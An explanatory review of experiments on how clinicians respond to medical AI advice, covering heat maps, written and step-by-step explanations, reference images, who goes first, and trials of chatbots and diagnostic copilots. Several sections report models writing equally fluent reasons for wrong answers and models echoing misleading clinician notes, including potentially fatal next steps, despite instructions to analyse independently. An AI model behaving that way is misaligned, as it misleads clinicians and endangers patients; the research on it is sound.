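Radiologists would miss fewer cancers because of the software's mistakes if they could tell when it was wrong. Many developers and regulators hope explanations will help, because a clinician who sees the reasons for the software's answer should be able to spot a bad reason and reject the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their software's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output.

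Explanations are meant to raise w in the break-even formula, the clinician's accuracy after wrong advice. But like a protocol link, an explanation could just make all advice more persuasive, right or wrong. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to include some wrong advice and give a comparison group the same advice without an explanation.

For medical images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's answer. In the small Milan study of mammograms, heat maps roughly halved overreliance, which gave some reason for optimism.

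### A biased model with its bias on display

A much larger experiment from 2023 gave a less encouraging result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of real patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any of which can cause respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray.

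University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. A model trained to be reasonably accurate raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Real software can learn such shortcuts from its training data. If doctors have often missed heart failure in women, for instance, a model trained on their records may learn to rate it as unlikely in women. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, so one biased prediction would cancel out the benefit of about four good ones.

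The heat maps did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy, although clinicians could have used them to spot the bias. For the model that relied on age, the maps highlighted features such as bone density, which tends to fall as people get older but has nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who saw that the bones were highlighted and the lungs were not had good reason to ignore the prediction. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the highlighted areas were clearly outside the lungs.

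Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is meant to communicate and what this particular one shows. In the pneumonia example, she would have to know that the colours mark what drove the prediction, and then work out for herself that the model was responding to the patient's age, because a heat map marks locations without giving the reason they mattered. She could easily dismiss the coloured bones as a glitch and search the lungs for the pneumonia the AI had led her to expect.

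### Boxes around the abnormality, or a typical example

An explanation can be about the particular X-ray or about how the tool works in general. In a 2022 experiment, researchers compared the two among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. The "local" explanation was a box drawn around the region of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The "global" explanation was a statement that the tool compares X-rays with typical examples of each disease, shown with the example for the diagnosis the tool had suggested.

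Each physician read eight chest X-rays, with correct advice on six and incorrect advice on two, the same mix that Gaube and colleagues used in 2021. The researchers described the tool as comparable to experts, although they had prepared its advice and explanations by hand. The physicians looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, then accepted, edited or rejected that advice.

After correct advice, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. After incorrect advice, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boxes helped physicians accept correct advice more than examples did, but there was no sign that boxes helped them reject incorrect advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than none.

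Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a box. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure of reliance without verification, which they called "simple trust". It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, so boxes apparently made physicians check less. Even if the small difference after wrong advice was real, boxes would still give better overall accuracy than typical examples as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time.

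When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the tool reported low confidence, and helped other physicians only if it reported high confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so perhaps non-radiologists needed a precise box to see the abnormality, while radiologists could already find the clearer abnormalities themselves. Physicians' ratings of the tool's usefulness did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation, so a hospital that asked its doctors which they preferred could miss the difference in accuracy.

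### True reasons for a wrong answer

Written explanations seem to solve the main problem with heat maps, because a sentence can describe what is wrong as well as where. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time.

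Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format. The heat map may have helped because it let readers check whether the written explanation described something visible in the coloured area.

Three radiologists had also scored how factually accurate each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's diagnosis was right. Readers did worse when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was full of mistakes. They tended to agree with a wrong diagnosis when its explanation was accurate. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led readers to agree.

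Checking an AI's reasons may not be enough for clinicians to catch its errors, because a reason can be true and still give little support to the diagnosis. Suppose an AI suggests a diagnosis of bleeding, and its explanation cites a hazy shadow in both lungs. The reader looks, sees the shadow and concludes that the AI is reliable. But infection and fluid can also cause a hazy shadow, so the reader also has to ask whether the finding fits bleeding better than the alternatives.

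### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

One possible remedy is a list of alternative diagnoses, which doctors already use to avoid settling on the first idea that fits. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested such a list against other formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case, producing 2,020 assessments.

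One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, an LLM that can also process images. The second group received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The third received a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The last received one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, a format called chain of thought.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI (margin of error 5.3 to 19.2 points). Those who saw a single diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate, and those who saw a list of diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically significant.

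The list did badly because radiologists followed it when it was wrong. If the first diagnosis on the list was incorrect, they still gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong advice about 30% of the time. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 65% of the cases and included it among the five in 80%, so in three of the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list.

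Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others. They also say the list lacked explicit reasoning for each diagnosis. This seems a weaker explanation, because their example gives a reason for or against every item, and the lists were slightly longer on average than the step-by-step explanations (209 words against 189).

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, which is true compared with the list but less clear compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases, about as often as those who saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have helped more with accepting correct advice. Radiologists who saw it followed correct advice 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw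 a single diagnosis.

GPT-4 also did better when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. Since the radiologists adopted about nine in ten correct answers, that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points separating the two groups.

To try to remove this advantage, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, and the group with step-by-step reasoning still did best. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, that group had no significant advantage, though they note that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. With only four to seven wrong answers per format, the experiment can't show how well each format protects against errors. The evidence against the list is stronger than the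 evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes radiologists better at catching mistakes.

### Students who overestimated the AI

A Chinese experiment measured how reliable people think AI suggestions are when they come with explanations. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 written cases each. The students chose a medicine from five options, so the task was treatment rather than diagnosis. GPT-4o, a later model from GPT-4's developer, gave the advice and was right 73% of the time. Half the students saw only its recommendation, and the other half also saw its reasoning.

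Instead of picking one answer, the students divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines, first on their own and again after seeing the advice. The size of the change indicates how accurate they took the AI to be. Suppose a student gives medicine B a 30% chance and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four options, she should raise B to

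0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 82%

where 0.0675 is the chance that the AI would recommend B if another medicine were correct. If she goes up to 93% instead, she is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

The students who saw explanations treated the AI as about 88% accurate when its advice was right and 79% accurate when its advice was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave even the wrong advice more weight than the AI's average recommendation deserved. Explanations raised the implied accuracy by 4.3 points, so they seem to have caused only part of this overrating.

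Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was usually right, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. The explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the advice was wrong.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not prevent the harm. Some students saw two options with percentages, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. With two options, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 3.1 points with a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues think the explanation removed the doubt the percentages raised.

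They trace the problem to how LLMs produce explanations. An unsure person often hesitates or hedges, which gives the listener a clue, but an LLM can write equally fluent reasons for a right answer and a wrong one. In one case, the explanation compared a man's cholesterol with recommended targets and described atorvastatin as a first-line drug for patients at very high risk. Facts like these would sound just as authoritative if a different drug were correct, so a reader can't judge the answer by the quality of the writing.

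### Laypeople and physicians looking at skin

The largest comparison of experts and non-experts comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. It always gave its diagnosis and confidence, and some participants also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis or a written explanation. Overall, AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

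| Shown to laypeople with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanation formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as you would expect if explanations simply make people follow the AI more. At this AI's accuracy, written explanations still gave the best average result. By these figures, they would do better than no explanation as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

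The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of more than 30 skin conditions and had to name the disease without a list of options, although the computer completed words as they typed. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were right only 11.5% of the time. The advice was right in about 79% of cases and raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation.

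Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, which added 25.8 points. Written explanations helped them least, adding 17.7 points. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made physicians do worse.

The lead author, Xuhai Xu, gives a plausible reason for this contrast in an article from his department, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

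But the physicians may have resisted wrong advice less than their accuracy suggests. They started with so few correct answers that their accuracy could hardly fall, while the laypeople started near 70%. A physician could also have followed bad advice without losing accuracy, by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. To detect this, the researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's answer.

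Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. They classed participants as "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases the AI also got right. This category includes people who trusted the AI completely, but also people who ignored it and were wrong on their own in every case it got wrong. More of the students than the physicians were in this category, which might mean they deferred more or knew less dermatology. The same ambiguity affects the finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw the AI.

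Among physicians, the share who were deferential by this measure rose by 19 points when a written explanation came before their own diagnosis instead of after it. The one clear benefit of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist, even if the explanation has not improved her own diagnosis.

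### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments could not detect equally large drops in accuracy. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment started out right 73% of the time, so a bad model could lower their accuracy substantially. In the dermatology experiment, physicians' accuracy had almost no room to fall. The results are therefore compatible, even though the first experiment suggests that clinicians are easily misled and the second suggests that they are not.

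Expertise helps people judge an explanation, but it doesn't always protect them from a convincing bad one. Khanna and colleagues found that the more competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves lost the most, 12.4 points, when an explanation accompanied wrong advice. Overconfident students with less knowledge gained the most on average, 9.9 points. The better students may have had more to lose because they would more often have chosen the right medicine alone. Their uncertainty probably also made them more willing to change their minds.

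This makes it harder for a hospital to apply the researchers' proposed remedy, which is to show explanations selectively, for example only to less competent users or only when the AI is very confident. They estimate that this would be worth more than explaining every answer, but their estimate extrapolates from students choosing medicines in an exam-style test to 500 million diagnoses a year. A hospital would also have to rank its doctors by competence and decide which of them may see the AI's reasons.

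An explanation's format determines what the reader has to do. With a box, she looks at one place. With a list, she chooses among the options and may forget to consider others. With step-by-step reasoning, she can check each step from the patient's symptoms and scan to the diagnosis. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, readers followed a wrong list much more often than wrong step-by-step reasoning, though the two formats also differed in the number of diagnoses they offered.

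It also matters whether readers can check the reason against something in front of them. If an explanation mentions a mass in the right eye, a radiologist can look for it on the scan. If it describes a drug as first-line treatment, a student who doesn't already know this can't check it against anything on the screen. A layperson who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can look at the mole, but may not know how much asymmetry is normal. In one of the dermatology cases, readers could have confirmed the written explanation and still been misled, because it correctly described a harmless but unusual mole as asymmetrical, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma.

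The AI in that experiment also added its written explanations afterwards. One program classified the photograph, and a separate LLM then wrote reasons for the result, whether it was right or wrong. Checking these reasons can show that a claimed feature is absent from the image, but not what the first program responded to. The heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues reflected what the model had used, but clinicians still failed to recognise the problem.

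### Giving readers something to compare

Another approach is to omit the AI's reasons and give clinicians material for checking its answer. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who found that explanations mostly fail to make people and AI together better than either alone, unless they help people verify the answer. Solomon's team tries to help clinicians do this for chest X-rays with a method called 2-factor retrieval.

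When the AI suggests a diagnosis, the software retrieves four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it, and the reader compares them with the patient's. The name comes from the two conditions for accepting the diagnosis: the software has to retrieve correct examples, and the reader has to see the resemblance. If the AI wrongly suggests an enlarged heart, for example, she will see four enlarged hearts next to a normal one, which should make the error obvious.

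They tested it in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, in which the AI made its errors on harder X-rays. Each physician read 12 X-rays: three with the example images, three with a heat map, three with the AI's diagnosis alone and three without AI.

| Support | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis with example images | 69% | 27% |
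| AI diagnosis with heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

When the AI was right, the physicians did five points better with example images than with the diagnosis alone, but the margins of error are about 12 points either way, so the difference could be chance. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. This is disappointing because the examples are meant to help physicians check the diagnosis, so they should have helped most when it was wrong. The physicians may not have compared the images carefully, or the differences between the images may have been too subtle.

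Example images seemed more helpful when physicians had little confidence in their answer. In those cases, physicians were right about 30% of the time with example images, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. The researchers think the examples helped physicians remember what the disease looks like. However, these percentages come from few readings, because each physician had only three X-rays of each type and gave a low confidence rating to only some of them.

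Example images are not new either, and other experiments with them had mixed results. The similar images in the dermatology experiment worked in much the same way, and laypeople were more likely to be misled when they saw these images than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues still recommend such images for the public because they encourage active comparison. In the experiment with 220 physicians, when the AI's advice was correct, physicians were less accurate if it came with a typical example than if it came with a box drawn on the X-ray. But they saw only one example and were told that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray, which may have encouraged them to accept the match instead of testing it.

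All of these designs show examples of the AI's suggested diagnosis but not of alternative diagnoses. A clinician can use them to judge whether a patient's X-ray looks like pneumonia, for example, but not whether it looks more like heart failure. A fairer test of whether clinicians can verify the AI's suggestion would show confirmed examples of both diseases next to the patient's X-ray.

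## Doctors working with chatbots: trials of access and of who goes first

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which suggestion and explanation each doctor saw. A doctor using a chatbot decides what to ask, how much of the patient's story to type in, and whether to mention her own opinion. Researchers first tested whether access alone improves doctors' diagnoses. After the first trial found little benefit, they studied the order in which the doctor and the AI give their assessments.

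### Access to GPT-4 in 2023

Most of the later work responds to a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they recruited 50 US physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 residents. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases have never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

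The scale has 19 points. Three are for naming plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A physician could get the final diagnosis wrong and still score 17 out of 19, or 89%. So the percentages measure how well physicians reasoned in their written answers, and a score of 76% does not mean that they diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

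Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, though this came from only three runs through the six cases.

Goh and colleagues suspect that much of the difference came from the prompts. They had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians had to write theirs during the test. They suggest training doctors in prompting or building ready-made prompts into clinical software. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first ideas. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

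GPT-4 helped physicians more when they were deciding what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians planned the care of five patients, again with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 gained 6.5 points (margin of error 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two more minutes on each case.

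### A system that compares two opinions

Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 meant to work with the doctor instead of just answering questions. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 clinicians used it on the same six cases with the same scoring. The team gave the model a long set of standing instructions that fixed the steps of the exchange, but did not retrain it.

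In the clinician-first group, 43 doctors worked out each case with their normal resources and recorded their answers. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently first, giving five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It then produced a table showing whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The doctors could discuss any of this with the system before keeping or revising their answers.

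The other 27 doctors, in the AI-first group, pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. The synthesis was optional for them, so the two groups differed in more than who went first.

Doctors averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the clinician-first group, compared with 75% for doctors using normal resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the averages of the doctors who used it.

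| Comparison | Difference in score (points) | Margin of error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first against normal resources | +9.9 | 4.7 to 15 | Yes |
| Clinician-first against normal resources | +6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 | Yes |
| AI-first against clinician-first | +3.0 | −1.7 to 7.6 | No |
| AI-first against clinician-first, final diagnosis and next steps only | +8.9 | 1.1 to 16 | Yes |

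No separate group worked with normal resources alone. The 75% comes from the clinician-first doctors' answers before they saw the AI's analysis. Their gain of 6.8 points is therefore a before-and-after difference in the same doctors, and some of it may come from taking a second look at the case.

Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system for the improvement over the 2023 trial. Doctors with normal resources scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone, so a better model doesn't explain the improvement. But the doctors in the second trial also had more experience with such tools: 39% were already using them every week, compared with 12% of those given GPT-4 in the first. In the first trial, physicians who used them more than monthly gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, although the margins of error are too wide to tell the groups apart. The second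 trial would have needed a group using ordinary ChatGPT to separate the effect of the design from that of experience.

The system also made some answers worse. In the clinician-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after doctors saw the AI's analysis, though it rose in 52. In one AI-first case, the AI reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The doctor noticed and the system corrected the claim. Mistakes like this are easy to catch when the criterion is a number, provided the doctor checks the notes.

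### The dispute over order

A clinician who makes her own diagnosis first can compare it with the AI's. If she sees the AI's diagnosis first, her thinking may start from it, an effect called anchoring. Everett and colleagues cite a 2022 radiology experiment that found anchoring. Going first may also help prevent deskilling, as the UCLA researchers noted.

The argument for showing the AI's answer first is that a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may defend it against a better one. Federico Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first, although they studied knee scans and heart tracings, not chatbots. The last row of the table above shows a difference in the same direction. In the small Milan study of mammograms, however, radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in either order.

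Average scores cannot settle whether doctors should see the AI's analysis first, because the scores depend on how good the AI is. If seeing it first makes doctors follow it more, that order will produce higher average scores whenever the AI is usually right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 12 points higher than doctors using normal resources, and nobody planted errors in its analysis, so the trial favoured the order that produced more agreement with the AI.

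Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-first doctors are right 92% of the time after right advice and 35% after wrong advice, while clinician-first doctors are right 86% and 55% of the time. AI-first doctors would then be more accurate overall if the AI were right in 90% of cases (86% against 83%), but less accurate if it were right in 70% (75% against 77%). The two orders are equally accurate when the AI is right in about 77% of cases. To choose between them, a hospital would need to know how accurate its AI is on its own patients and how its doctors respond to wrong advice in each order. Neither Goh nor Everett and colleagues measured responses to wrong advice in each order.

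### When the doctor's opinion changes the AI's

The AI also anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked how many of 29 AI analyses from each group contained all three diagnoses proposed by a doctor in the clinician-first group. The share was 48% in the clinician-first group, compared with 3% in the AI-first group, where the model had not seen those diagnoses. This happened even though the model was instructed to ignore the doctor's answers until it had finished its own analysis.

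So in the clinician-first group, the chatbot's second opinion often partly repeated the doctor's own. If the doctor is wrong, this is worse than no second opinion, because what looks like an independent source repeats her mistake.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's notes affect a model's analysis of a case. They ran eight models in 21 settings that varied how much the model reasoned before answering, using 61 difficult published cases and a simulated clinician. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received it again with either an expert's notes, which included the right diagnosis, or misleading notes, which left it out.

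With the expert's notes, every model was more likely to include the right diagnosis in its list, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from models repeating the answer in the notes. With the misleading notes, the likelihood fell by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings.

Models varied widely around this average. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5, from 2025, fell by 10.4 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. A hospital could therefore reduce the problem by its choice of model and settings, but one model's result is weak evidence of how another will perform.

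The misleading notes also proposed next steps that could harm the patient, and independent clinicians had graded these steps by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to death. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. The second, simpler remedy was to signal in the prompt that the clinician was unsure. With this change, three recent models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

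These results suggest another way to settle the dispute over who should go first. Software could send only the case to the model, store its analysis, and hide it until the doctor has recorded her own, so that neither opinion influences the other before they are compared. In the clinician-first group of the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted in the case and their answers together, so their answers could have influenced the model's analysis.

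### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In a consultation, unlike in a written case, the doctor has to find the facts herself, so an AI that makes suggestions during the conversation can influence her questions as well as her diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested such an assistant with 13 family doctors in Madrid in spring 2025. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o from a script.

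The assistant, also based on GPT-4o, transcribed the conversation, displayed a changing list of diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and physical examinations. It used retrieval, searching more than 1,000 clinical practice guidelines for relevant passages and passing them to the model. The trial did not test a version without the guidelines, so it cannot show what they added.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (margin of error 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points and not statistically significant. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so a gain was easier to show than in the trials where doctors could use UpToDate and Google. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

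To measure overreliance, the researchers ran the assistant in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it. This let them measure how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI on their own, which the early mammogram and X-ray experiments could not do. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who had not seen it, so not all of the 57% can be attributed to overreliance. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance.

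The published counts also allow a rough estimate of what the suggestions did to accuracy.

| AI's main suggestion | First diagnosis correct, suggestion visible | First diagnosis correct, suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

The bottom row comes from subtraction, which assumes that every match with a right suggestion was a correct diagnosis. The comparison also does not adjust for the same doctors and cases appearing repeatedly. On these figures, a right suggestion raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis by about 18 points and a wrong one lowered it by about as much, so the assistant would improve accuracy only if it was right more than about half the time. It was right in 62% of the consultations.

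The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of the cases, where doctors did 43.9 points better with it, but they did 7.7 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the researchers called a case hard if the doctors without the assistant got it wrong. Bad luck in that group would make a case look harder and also make the assistant look more helpful on it, so the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis.

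In all of these trials, the AI's errors occurred naturally. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in an LLM's advice and gave it to physicians trained in AI literacy. Cusacovich and colleagues cite this randomised trial among studies in which incorrect AI output lowered clinicians' performance, so the training did not fully protect the physicians. Because all of them had the training, the trial cannot show whether it protected them partially.

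### Certified software that saved time

General chatbots such as ChatGPT are not medical devices, but Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant, received European certification in March 2025, so companies can sell it for medical use. Philipps University Marburg's trial registration, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, indicates that Prof. Valmed retrieves documents to support its answers, as the Madrid assistant does.

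MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a trial of Prof. Valmed. Johannes Knitza and colleagues in Marburg asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three cases of rare inflammatory disease, using either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. The results are in a preprint that is not yet peer-reviewed.

Physicians using Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for physicians without it. Those using it took 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206. When second and third choices were also counted, physicians using it were right in 49.2% of cases and the others in 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

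The physicians had also given a first answer before consulting anything. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the AI group and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the other group. Without the second group, Prof. Valmed would appear to have raised accuracy by 11 points. The before-and-after comparison by Everett and colleagues is weaker because it lacks such a group, although their doctors had already used normal resources for their first answers, so a second look probably helped them less.

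Prof. Valmed alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts, no better than the physicians who used it. Yesil Science concludes that capable software failed to improve human decisions, but the software wasn't very capable on these cases. Three cases are also a narrow test, since a tool that always recognised one of the diseases and always missed the other two would score 33.3%.

The more worrying result is that physicians were more overconfident after using Prof. Valmed. Before using it, they were 39% confident on average and right 22% of the time. Afterward, they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. The control group was overconfident too. The researchers also reported substantial overreliance on the AI, but only from an exploratory analysis.

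Saving almost two minutes per case is useful if accuracy stays the same, but doctors may have saved the time by checking less. In several trials where AI improved scores, people took longer with it. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with an LLM were more accurate than those without one and spent 505 seconds per case instead of 287. Physicians in the management trial and doctors in Madrid also took longer. This doesn't prove that the extra time caused the improvement, and in Madrid the length of a consultation did not predict whether the diagnosis was right.

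### Does the doctor now lower the result?

In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, describes such results as a challenge to the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person with a computer should do better than either alone. If doctors make the AI's answers worse, it is hard to justify giving them the final decision.

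The best-known recent evidence of AI's strength is Brodeur and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in April 2026. They tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering, on records from a Boston emergency department. They compared it with two experienced physicians at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). The model and the physicians worked from the same records.

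The study covered 76 patients. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Araştırma* reports that the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians. The difference is roughly nine to 13 patients. On five treatment-planning cases, the model scored 89% and doctors with normal resources scored 34%.

Emergency records are a better test than tidy exam cases because they are incomplete and written in a hurry. But the model saw only text, and Narang (2026) points out that clinical practice also involves visual and auditory cues. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told KIOS that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The emergency comparison also tested AI alone against doctors alone, so it cannot show whether a doctor using o1-preview would have made its answers better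 or worse.

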